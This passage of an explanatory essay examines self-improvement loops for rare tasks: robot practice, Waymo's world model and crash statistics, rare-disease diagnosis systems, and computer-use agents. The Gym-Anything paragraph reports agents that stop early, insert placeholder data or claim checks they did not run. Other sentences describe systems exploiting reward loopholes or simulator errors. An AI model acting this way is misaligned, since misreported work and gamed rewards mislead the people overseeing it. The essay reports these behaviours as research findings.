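This is a particular problem for rare tasks, because few robots will be doing them at any one time. In the fleet experiment, each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so smaller fleets got less practice in total. With only eight robots, practice made performance worse on both phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because the successful attempts were too few and too similar to cover the ways the robots failed. A small fleet could practise for longer, but it would still encounter a narrower range of objects, lighting and mechanical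 quirks than a large one.

Simulated practice can run faster than physical practice and reset automatically, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that learned simulators cannot replace measurements of the physical world.

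## Rare events on the road

Self-driving cars can't practise their hardest tasks on public roads, such as reacting to a child running out from behind a van, the way a robot can drop a shirt and try again. These events also make up a tiny part of the data a car records, because most driving is uneventful.

Driving became the standard example of the long tail because the rare hazards are varied and a mistake can kill someone. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The car then meets a hazard of some kind every 100,000 miles, so a person who drives 12,000 miles a year meets one about every eight years.

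Large fleets encounter more rare events. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In this example, a fleet driving that far would encounter about 500 hazards. They would include about 390 of the 1,000 kinds, and about 300 of those would appear only once.

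### Three hundred million miles

Rare events also make safety hard to measure. Suppose a developer wants to show that a certain type of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars must drive so far without such a crash that, if the true rate were one in 100 million, they would have had only a 5% chance of managing it. The required distance *n* therefore satisfies

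(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/100,000,000), or about 300 million miles. As a rule of thumb, the distance is three times the average gap between events that the developer wants to rule out. A single crash along the way raises it to about 474 million miles, and two crashes raise it to 630 million.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) described this problem early, in *Driving to safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

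Safety is easiest to show if the cars cause no deaths. If they did cause deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, a test to show the difference would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock calculate that even this test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers.

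Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone, and would need other methods. Software updates make this harder, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

Simulation is an alternative. In a conventional simulator, programmers write the rules for how things move. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will follow a given action. A system can practise by trying actions in the simulator and keeping those with good predicted results.

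EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari video games, is a simple case. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained it on 100,000 moves per game, about two hours of play. One part of its network turns the last few screens into a compact list of numbers, called a state. A second part predicts the next state from the current one and a possible move. Other parts predict the points the move will earn, how well the game will go from there, and which moves look promising.

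Before each real move, EfficientZero uses these predictions to simulate 50 look-aheads. It starts with the promising moves, looks a little further ahead along each, and returns most often to those that lead to high predicted scores. The number of visits to each move becomes a training target, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves it previously had to search for. EfficientZero then uses the results of the real game to correct the simulator's predictions.

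For each real step, EfficientZero runs dozens of short look-aheads, which *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes as simulated games, although they don't cover whole games. At 50 per move, 100,000 moves involve about 5 million look-aheads, plus more when EfficientZero goes back over its stored games with an improved network. Whether it learns from less experience than a person does therefore depends on whether these look-aheads count as experience.

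On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, EfficientZero's median over 26 games was 109%. The human testers also had about two hours to get used to each game. The mean was higher, at 194%, but more than a quarter of that came from one game, Breakout. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. DQN, an earlier system without a learned simulator, had a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

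Most of the improvement came from a better simulator. MuZero, the DeepMind system that EfficientZero builds on, reached a median of only 23% with the same two hours. MuZero's simulator learns from scores and chosen moves, which provide little information per step. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the state it computes from the actual next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this comparison, its median fell to 34%.

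The simulator can learn only from what happens in those two hours of play. In Private Eye, EfficientZero scored 97 points and the human tester scored 69,571. EfficientZero probably never came across most of the actions that earn points, so its simulator could not have learned to predict them.

EfficientZero's simulator also becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. If each predicted step had a 99% chance of being right, the chance of 50 steps in a row being right would be only 61%. Ye and colleagues warn that a system trained on simulated experience can exploit the simulator's errors. For instance, if simulated drivers always brake when a car cuts in front of them, a driving system could learn that cutting in is safe.

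Steering also needs finer control than a game's few buttons allow. To apply EfficientZero to simulated robots, Ye and colleagues reduced each movement to five settings. A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), also covers continuous control, in which a movement can take any value.

### Generated driving scenes

A driving simulator has to produce what the car's sensors would detect. The driving software receives images and chooses how to steer and brake, and the simulator generates the next images to match. A real near miss happens only once, but if the simulated car crashes, the run can restart from the same moment with a different choice. The essay on learning on the job argues that current AI systems need such repetition because of their poor sample efficiency.

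In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to simulate data from its own sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry learn only from the driving data their developers collect, so they have little information about events their cars have never encountered.

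Engineers can request a rare scene in several ways:

- They can describe it in words, such as a tornado ahead or snow on a tropical street. Words can also change the weather or time of day in an existing scene.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, for example to place a broken-down truck across the lane.
- They can take a recorded drive and change what the Waymo car does, to find out whether it could have gone ahead safely where it actually gave way.
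- They can supply a video from a dashboard camera or phone, which the model converts into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo says the generated scenes are highly realistic and prepare its software for rare situations. Its announcement supports this with sample videos, including a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, but doesn't report how much the simulator improves driving. The announcement emphasizes testing more than training, though Gizmodo quotes a Google DeepMind post saying the scenes are for training autonomous vehicles.

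A direct test would be to train two copies of the driving software, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare them on real recordings of rare events that neither had seen. Waymo's overall safety record can't replace this test, because it also reflects the cars' sensors, maps and ordinary driving data. The record also includes nearly 200 million driverless miles driven before the company announced the model.

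### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Sceptics object that a simulator can't teach a driving system about an event unless the simulator already represents that event correctly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* calls this a catch-22, because current models can't generate accurate data about messy real environments without first being trained on enough of it.

One reply is that many rare events consist of familiar parts. A model that has learned how trucks and roads look can probably depict a truck facing the wrong way on a road. Another reply is that an event can be rare for Waymo's cars but common in video. Many people have filmed tornadoes, for example, though few robotaxis have encountered one, so general video provides an outside signal.

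Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. But by then the teenager has spent years watching how people, animals and objects move. Training on general video may give a simulator part of the same background.

These replies cover some kinds of event better than others.

| Event | What the simulator can draw on | What it may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A truck facing the wrong way | Ordinary traffic, rearranged | How other drivers react |
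| A tornado or a flooded street | General video | Lidar readings, grip on the road |
| An elephant in the road | Video of elephants and of roads | How the animal reacts to the car |
| A hazard that someone filmed from a car | The recording itself | What follows if the car acts differently |
| A hazard unlike anything on video | Very little | Almost everything |

In training, the most important errors are about how other road users react and how well tires grip the road, because these errors determine which choices look safe. A simulator can produce realistic images and still make them. EfficientZero's bad predictions soon show up when the next real screen of the game appears, but a robotaxi may never enter a real tornado and collect the data to correct its simulator. Simulations of patients with rare diseases have the same problem.

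Someone also has to think of an event before requesting it from a simulator. Randomly changing road layouts and traffic can produce combinations that no engineer thought of. But the more unusual the result, the harder it is to judge whether the simulator has depicted it correctly.

Simulation also doesn't measure how often an event happens on real roads, so simulated miles can't simply count towards the 300 million. Developers can still combine real and simulated driving to estimate a crash rate. Suppose a fleet meets wrong-way trucks 27 times in 270 million miles, or once every 10 million. If the software crashes in 2% of 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is one such crash in 500 million miles. Measuring that rate directly would take billions of miles. However, the estimate depends on the simulated trucks behaving like real ones, and it leaves out hazards the fleet has never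 met.

### Decades instead of hours

AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours of training. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that self-driving cars learned in a similar way, from their own practice, but took decades. According to Transformer's summary of their case study, safety and practical considerations limited how quickly the cars could learn from each round of practice. Sceptics of rapid AI progress expect the same slow pace in other real-world tasks.

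The industry's history gives this argument some support. Google's test cars began driving in 2009, but Waymo's driverless service didn't open to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. A single accident could also end a company's practice. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two that contributed to the closure of whole programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

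Besides being safer to practise than driving, chess could be simulated exactly. Its rules are short and complete, so AlphaZero had an exact simulator from the start and could play millions of games at computer speed. Traffic has no such rules, so the cars would have had to practise in real time even if crashes had been harmless.

Waymo's cars gained driving experience much faster once they were safe enough to operate without a driver. Their driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. At its 2026 pace of 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet takes less than three days to match the 1.3 million test miles driven from 2009 to 2015.

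Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data reported in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, but an empty car can also encounter rare hazards.

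These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about how long self-driving cars took to reach this point. They also suggest that progress need not stay slow. Safety limits restricted the cars most when they were least reliable, much as models need some initial success before they can learn from practice. If a good simulator could provide that early practice, another physical task might not take as long as driving did, but Waymo's results don't test this.

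### The safety record in 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. El Español gives the rates of crashes with injuries as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

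Outside researchers have found a similar advantage in earlier data. In a preprint that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in July 2026, Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

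By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes carried no one who could be injured.

The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures, so it isn't fully independent, and its judgements about police reports are subjective. But only a very large error would remove the whole difference. Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.

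The evidence is much thinner for rare outcomes. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. They had no fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a useful comparison of deaths is becoming possible. Waymo's headline figure doesn't allow that comparison because it combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's mileage is also close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the company reached it years after release, and only by carrying paying passengers.

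Crash rates are also a poor measure of how self-driving cars handle tornadoes or wrong-way trucks. They average over all driving, so a car could fail at nearly every such event and still have a good record, just as a language model can have a low average error and still get rare facts wrong. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

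Waymo is now adding places with different hazards. In September 2026 it began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations. Denver, for example, gets far more snow than any of the five areas in Waymo's safety figures.

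## Diagnosing rare diseases

*Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph* points out that the size of the population limits the number of clinical records for a rare disease. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can encounter more rare hazards by running more cars. Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of records by training models on simulated patients and by having language models search what doctors have published.

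### How few patients there are

Counts of rare diseases range from over 6,000, in *The impact* by the European alliance of patient organisations, EURORDIS, to more than 10,000, in *rare disease facts* by its American counterpart, NORD. The US National Institutes of Health raised its count from 7,000 to 10,000 within a year, according to Citeline's *6,000, 7,000, 10,000?* About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, which EURORDIS puts at fewer than 500 people in the European Union.

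Rare disease patients in Europe wait about five years on average from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis, and 60% are misdiagnosed first, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *ECRD 2026* (2026). NORD reports a similar delay in the US.

Money could fix part of the shortage by connecting the hospital systems that hold many of the existing records. But even large collections have few cases per disease. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; not the Absolute Zero team) assembled 67,795 cases from published papers, public datasets and hospitals. Across 7,000 diseases, that would average fewer than ten cases each, and some diseases would have even fewer because real cases are not spread evenly.

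### How to simulate a patient

A simulated patient is a medical record that a program generates from a disease's known symptoms and genes. *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization* describes an early version, in which the program assigns each symptom independently, with a probability equal to its recorded frequency. If 25% of real patients have one symptom and 50% have another, 12.5% of simulated patients will have both. Among real patients, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

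Records this tidy are also too easy to diagnose. Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions*, therefore built a program that makes them messier. Take an invented disease that causes seizures, a cleft palate and loss of hearing for high tones:

1. The program starts with the disease's known gene and symptoms, as listed in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases.
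2. It drops some symptoms, such as the cleft palate, because doctors rarely observe everything.
3. It makes others vaguer, so the loss of hearing for high tones becomes "hearing loss".
4. It adds unrelated problems, such as asthma, according to how common they are in insurance claims for people of the same age.
5. It adds misleading genes, such as one that causes a different disease with seizures.

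A finished patient has an average of 18 symptoms and 14 candidate genes, and the task is to work out which gene is responsible. The program takes 0.08 seconds per patient, so the full set of 42,680 patients, 20 for each of 2,134 diseases, takes about an hour.

To check how realistic these simulated patients were, Alsentzer and colleagues compared 2,420 of them with 121 real ones from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US programme for people whom ordinary testing has failed to diagnose. The two groups had similar numbers of symptoms and candidate genes. A classifier still told them apart with 94.9% accuracy, mostly from symptoms that were uncommon in one group and almost absent from the other. This accuracy may be misleadingly high, since always answering "simulated" would score 95% on a 20-to-1 mix. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the differences to quirks in how the UDN records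 symptoms. That is plausible, but one would also expect a simulator to make mistakes with uncommon symptoms.

The simulated patients also had far fewer new diseases. Alsentzer and colleagues limited the medical knowledge they used to what was on record in 2015, so they could treat later discoveries as new.

| What was on record in 2015 | Simulated patients | Real UDN patients |
|---|---|---|
| The disease and the gene that causes it | 85% | 58% |
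| The disease, but not its link to this gene | 12% | 8% |
| Neither the disease nor its link to this gene | 3% | 34% |

Six widely used gene-ranking programs, given only knowledge available in 2015, recovered known links between genes and diseases well but did poorly on patients with new diseases.

### SHEPHERD

*Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* (Alsentzer, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SHEPHERD, an AI system that learns to diagnose from simulated patients. The simulator picks the disease and its gene before it generates the symptoms, so the right answer is always available in training. Doctors therefore don't need to check SHEPHERD's answers during training, but the simulator's answers can be no more accurate than the records it is based on.

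SHEPHERD also learns from a knowledge graph, a network of known links between genes, diseases and symptoms. This one has over 5 million links of 30 types, according to *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*. The graph can help with a disease that has no recorded patients. Suppose a patient has seizures, hearing loss and a fault in a gene that no one has connected with any disease. If that gene works closely with another whose faults cause seizures and hearing loss, the model can use that connection to rank the patient's faulty gene highly.

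Alsentzer, Li and colleagues report that SHEPHERD can find the correct diagnosis for patients with new genetic diseases and can retrieve other patients with similar conditions. An accurate gene ranking is more impressive when the shortlist is longer. With 14 candidates, a random order puts the right gene first 7% of the time and in the top five 36% of the time. Naming a disease from thousands of possibilities is much harder, so scores on the two tasks aren't comparable.

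### Searching the literature

DeepRare, a system that Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, diagnoses diseases without any special training. An ordinary language model first converts a doctor's notes into standard symptom terms. It then searches the web, medical databases and the bank of 67,795 cases, and uses older diagnostic programs. It drafts a list of possible diseases from the results and searches again for evidence for or against each one. If it rules them all out, it starts over with a wider search.

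DeepRare, given only symptoms, ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average across its main test sets. The best language model without search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, scored 33%. DeepRare's score varied a lot with the source of the cases, from 78% on a small set from research papers to 29% on records from a Boston hospital.

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians on 163 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Each physician had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare and the physicians received the same list of symptoms, and the physicians could use search engines but not AI.

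| | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on average | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours DeepRare, because its case bank included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital, and because physicians normally examine and question a patient instead of reading a list. The comparison shows that DeepRare is good at one step of diagnosis, but the effect on patients is still unproven, as BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) notes.

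Adding genetic data for 168 Xinhua patients raised DeepRare's first-choice accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%. That 29-point gain is about as large as the one DeepRare's whole search process gave its underlying model on public cases. Zhao and colleagues also had specialists classify 200 of DeepRare's failures. In 41%, DeepRare had weighted some symptoms wrongly, which better reasoning might fix. In another 38.5%, it had confused diseases with similar symptoms, which doctors usually need another test to tell apart.

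*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a similar system, Deep-DxSearch, to search, and attributes the system's gains on rare diseases to the confirmed cases it retrieves. Training a model to imitate correct answers instead often made it worse at diagnosing patients from other sources, apparently because it memorised which symptoms went with which disease. Small translation models trained by imitation had the same problem with unfamiliar languages.

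### Fifty cases and a page of advice

*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improvement loop that changes written instructions instead of a model's weights. A language model follows the instructions on 50 practice cases. A second model works out where the reasoning failed and proposes changes, and clinicians decide which to accept. The resulting system, liteOdyssey, uses the final instructions along with search and medical databases.

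| Test cases | Model alone | liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,243 public cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Public cases of 679 diseases absent from the practice cases | 25.9% | 59.0% |
| Public cases of diseases missing from Orphanet's index | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 UDN patients | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The second row is good evidence that the instructions don't just encode the practice diseases. The instructions also worked with other companies' models. But the gain reflects the search tools as well as the clinicians' advice, and it shrank from 33 points on public cases to 4 on UDN patients, even after Nguyen and colleagues had adapted the instructions with 50 UDN cases. UDN patients are harder to diagnose, since standard testing had already failed to find a diagnosis. Public cases may also be easier to look up.

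### Whether the test answers were already available

Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of test cases from DeepRare's case bank. For the hospital data, they tested the system on recent patients and let it search only older ones. Answers to cases from published papers can still leak, because the language model may have read the paper in pretraining or a web search may find it during the test.

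*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured another kind of leak, using a simpler program that compares a patient's symptoms with a profile of each disease. Curators compile these profiles from published papers, often including the one that described the test patient. The table shows how often the program ranked the right disease first, before and after the researchers removed symptoms from the profiles that came only from that paper.

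| Diseases | Cases whose own paper fed the profile | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less rare | 74.5% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Ultra-rare | 60.6% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Prevalence unknown | 89.9% | 67.5% | 18.0% |

A stricter version removed every symptom that the patient's own paper supported, even if other papers confirmed it, and accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2%. This version probably removes too much, because it deletes well-established knowledge, but the milder one may remove too little, because most of the confirming papers also supplied test patients with the same disease. When a disease is known from only a handful of patients, it is very hard to find test patients who did not contribute to the medical knowledge about it.

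Newly published cases avoid some of these problems. *LiveClin* (2026) built a test from recent case reports, 84% of them about rare conditions, and found that the stronger models did about equally well on rare and common ones. This suggests that rarity alone need not make a strong model less accurate. However, doctors tend to publish reports about common conditions when something about the case is unusual, so the test doesn't compare rare conditions with everyday cases of common ones.

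### What a simulated patient leaves out

A simulator can drop, blur and recombine recorded symptoms, but it can't add one that doctors have never noticed. If a disease also causes mild kidney damage and no one has tested for it, kidney damage will appear in simulated patients only as random noise. A model trained on these patients will learn that kidney damage is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and simulating twenty thousand patients instead of twenty won't correct the error. The data-processing inequality sets this limit on any closed loop.

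Records of the symptoms and genes linked to rare diseases have large gaps. PhenoBrain, one of the older programs that DeepRare consults, had to allow for patients with many symptoms that the records of their disease didn't list, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) trained a model on real and synthetic cases of 5,877 diseases but had to leave out nearly 2,000 others because no source linked them to symptoms. Knowledge of the genes involved is even patchier. More than 80% of rare diseases probably have a genetic cause, but researchers have identified it for fewer than half of those, according to *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations*.

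Models can make informed guesses about some of the missing links. *INDIGENA*, for example, uses the symptoms of a previously undescribed disease to predict which genes might cause it. Laboratories can use these predictions to decide which genes to investigate, but the predictions remain guesses until someone confirms them. The model has no basis for a guess about a gene if researchers have recorded almost nothing about it.

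### How a diagnosis becomes new data

New information about a rare disease becomes available when someone confirms a diagnosis, usually with a genetic test. Doctors may then publish the case, and curators add the patient's symptoms to the disease's profile, which simulators and search systems can use. For a very rare disease, one patient can change the profile a lot. If two of four known patients have hearing loss, its recorded frequency is 50%, and a fifth patient with hearing loss raises it to 60%.

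But these patients arrive slowly. A disease that affects one person in a million affects about 450 people in the EU. If they live for 50 years on average, about nine new patients are born there each year, and each will typically wait five years for a diagnosis. Operators of the 96 phone-packing robots labelled more than a thousand times as many attempts in one day as there are new patients in a year. Using doctors' first diagnoses as labels would be faster, but if 60% of patients are misdiagnosed at first, most of those labels would be wrong.

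Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. Once Orphanet lists a new disease's gene and symptoms, the simulator can produce 20 simulated patients in under two seconds. Getting the disease listed is slower, because a single patient seldom proves that a gene causes a disease. Researchers usually look for a second, unrelated person with a fault in the same gene and similar symptoms. Sometimes that person hasn't been born yet, but if they are already in a hospital's records, SimPheny can shorten the search by comparing patients with one another instead of with lists of known genes.

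## What decides whether a bootstrapping loop works

The eight cases differ in how quickly a verdict arrives, how reliable it is, how good the system was at the start and how much people contributed. Lean can check a finished proof almost immediately, while a rare-disease patient typically waits five years for a confirmed diagnosis. The table lists human and programming languages in separate rows because their verifiers have so little in common.

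| Case | Outside signal | Reliability of the verifier | Cost and speed of a trial | Competence at the start | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on own text | None | No verifier | Seconds of computing | A working language model | The original training text |
| Formal mathematics | Lean's verdicts | Nearly perfect for proofs; doesn't cover mistranslated problems | Minutes of computing, or days for hard problems | Some proofs, after training on human ones | Lean, its library, a million problems |
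| Self-set problems | Program runs; none with a vote | Exact for programs; 79% falling to 63% for R-Zero's vote | Seconds of computing | Many correct answers | Pretraining text, the form of the tasks |
| Small document sets | The documents | Usually no verifier; SEAL uses test questions | 30–45 seconds for SEAL | Good at using a document in the prompt | The documents, SEAL's questions |
| Rare human languages | Speakers and their translations | Rough for automatic scores; good for speakers, who sometimes disagree | Fast for automatic scores, slow for speakers | Weak without a dictionary or examples | Grammars, dictionaries, translated sentences |
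| Rare programming languages | Program runs | Exact on each test, but tests have gaps | Seconds of computing | Almost none without tools | Documentation, problems, tests |
| Robots | What happens to the objects | Good when people judge; weaker when the robot scores itself | Minutes, plus a reset | At least 22% success where reported | Demonstrations, corrections, labels, resets |
| Rare road events | Driving data and general video | Unknown for scenes nobody has recorded | Fast in simulation; slow and dangerous on roads | Safe in ordinary traffic | Driving data, videos, requests for scenes |
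| Rare diseases | Confirmed diagnoses | Good, usually from a genetic test | 0.08 seconds for a simulated patient; years for a real one | About a third right for a strong model without search | Case reports, disease records |

Every row includes human work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation but may use verifiers and teacher models. AlphaProof's main training meets this definition, but training a robot whose operators label every attempt does not.

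### Feedback, coverage and scale

In the Google DeepMind position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argued that a closed system can master any skill its designers want if it meets three conditions. The feedback it receives must be informative and match what the designers want. The data it generates must cover everything they care about. It must also have enough computing power and memory.

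Schaul's example is a system meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The system writes proofs, Lean checks them, and each newly proved theorem from a fixed list earns a reward. The system can also add intermediate results of its own. Over time it may learn which of these are worth reusing and eventually become able to prove the hypothesis. The system is "closed" in the sense that nothing new enters from the world, but it includes Lean from the start. It stays within the limit set by the data-processing inequality because it only works out what the axioms already determine.

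Schaul points out that practice can correct a system's behaviour but not the feedback itself. If a reward has a loophole, more training makes the system better at using it. Even with good feedback, the system may never try the right behaviour, so some initial success should be a separate condition.

Schaul sets scale aside because computing power keeps growing. That's reasonable for proofs, but more computing doesn't speed up physical practice or the arrival of new patients. For real-world tasks, the system must be able to repeat its trials many times. This leaves four conditions: a signal that separates right from wrong, repeatable trials, some success at the start, and a continuing supply of problems the system can learn from. These conditions come from looking back over eight cases, so the same cases can't be used to test them.

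### A signal that separates right from wrong

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability *p*, and a verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. Among the accepted attempts, the odds of right to wrong are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

so the verifier multiplies the model's own odds by *t*/*f*. For example, if a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% of what it trains on is right.

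As with the robots' success detectors, a verifier's errors do the most harm to rare skills. Lean's *f* is close to zero, so it can pick out a proof that the model finds once in a million attempts. A majority vote's *t*/*f*, by contrast, falls as the model gets worse.

A loop can also work without anyone marking answers, as long as outside information makes right answers more likely than wrong ones. In self-distillation, this information is the teacher's copy of the manual, and in back-translation it is the stories that real speakers wrote. Retraining on plain generated text adds no such information, and it was the only case where capable models got slightly worse.

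### Trials that the system can repeat

A task can be easy to check but hard to practise. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a project with one feature missing. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but a thousand agents can't all practise the same checkout because Amazon would detect and block them. Starting a business or winning a court case is even harder to practise, because the result takes months or years to arrive and nobody can rerun the attempt with one decision changed.

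This matters a lot to a learner that sees only wins and losses. Suppose a new style of opening argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The lawyer would need about 3,120 cases, half with each style, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 cases a year, that would take 156 years. A thousand coding agents could make the same number of attempts in about three rounds.

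Human lawyers learn faster because they notice how a judge reacts and why an argument failed. Patel's point therefore depends on current models' poor sample efficiency.

Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. He asks why progress there has been so slow when the results are so easy to check. Two other causes he mentions are that pretraining data contains much less high-quality visual material than text, and that video quickly fills up a model's prompt.

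Scores from 2026 make "slow" look out of date for short tasks. OSWorld, a standard test, has 369 tasks on a real desktop. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model scored 12.24% in the original evaluation, compared with 72.36% for people, and that by July 2026 leading agents exceeded 85% on the updated version, OSWorld-Verified. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%.

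Agents still complete only a minority of long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its average task took an agent over 250 steps, compared with under 30 in the first OSWorld. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person to do one of the newer tasks at about 1.6 hours. In the benchmark's first results, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. On a later Steel.dev leaderboard, the best full-completion score is 32.0% and some partial-credit scores are above 75%, though the leaderboard mixes versions of the test and includes results that companies reported themselves.

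Patel expected rapid progress once AI systems could build copies of common applications for agents to practise on, and AI systems have started building them. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one agent sets up software for practice and a second audits the work. The audit is necessary because even strong agents stop early, fill the software with placeholder data or claim to have checked things they haven't. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports that automation cuts the time to build a practice environment from hours to minutes. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), coding agents clone whole websites.

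According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), specialised computer-use models often train in environments that developers generate in large numbers and where results can be checked. The timing fits Patel's explanation, but none of these sources separates the effects of repeatable practice from those of better vision or longer prompts. Developers can also copy a shop's website more easily than they can copy the customers, suppliers and rivals that decide whether the shop makes money.

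### Some success at the start

Repeating trials doesn't help if they all fail, which is the cold-start condition. Demonstrations, tools and partial credit can all get a system past it. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes another method for computer-use agents, which requires software whose state can be saved. When an agent can't finish a task, the system saves the software's state at each milestone it has verified, and later attempts continue from there.

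Suppose a task has five stages and the agent has a one in ten chance of completing each stage. If it starts from the beginning every time, it finishes once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the system saves its progress after each stage, the agent needs an average of ten attempts per stage, or 50 short attempts in all. The agent can then train on the successful route through the task.

Saved progress needs a way to check each stage and a way to go back, which physical repairs rarely allow.

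### Problems that still teach something

Too much success also stops the learning. As in R-Zero, a NorthCUA agent learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same result. With *n* attempts and a success rate of *p*, the probability of a mixed result is

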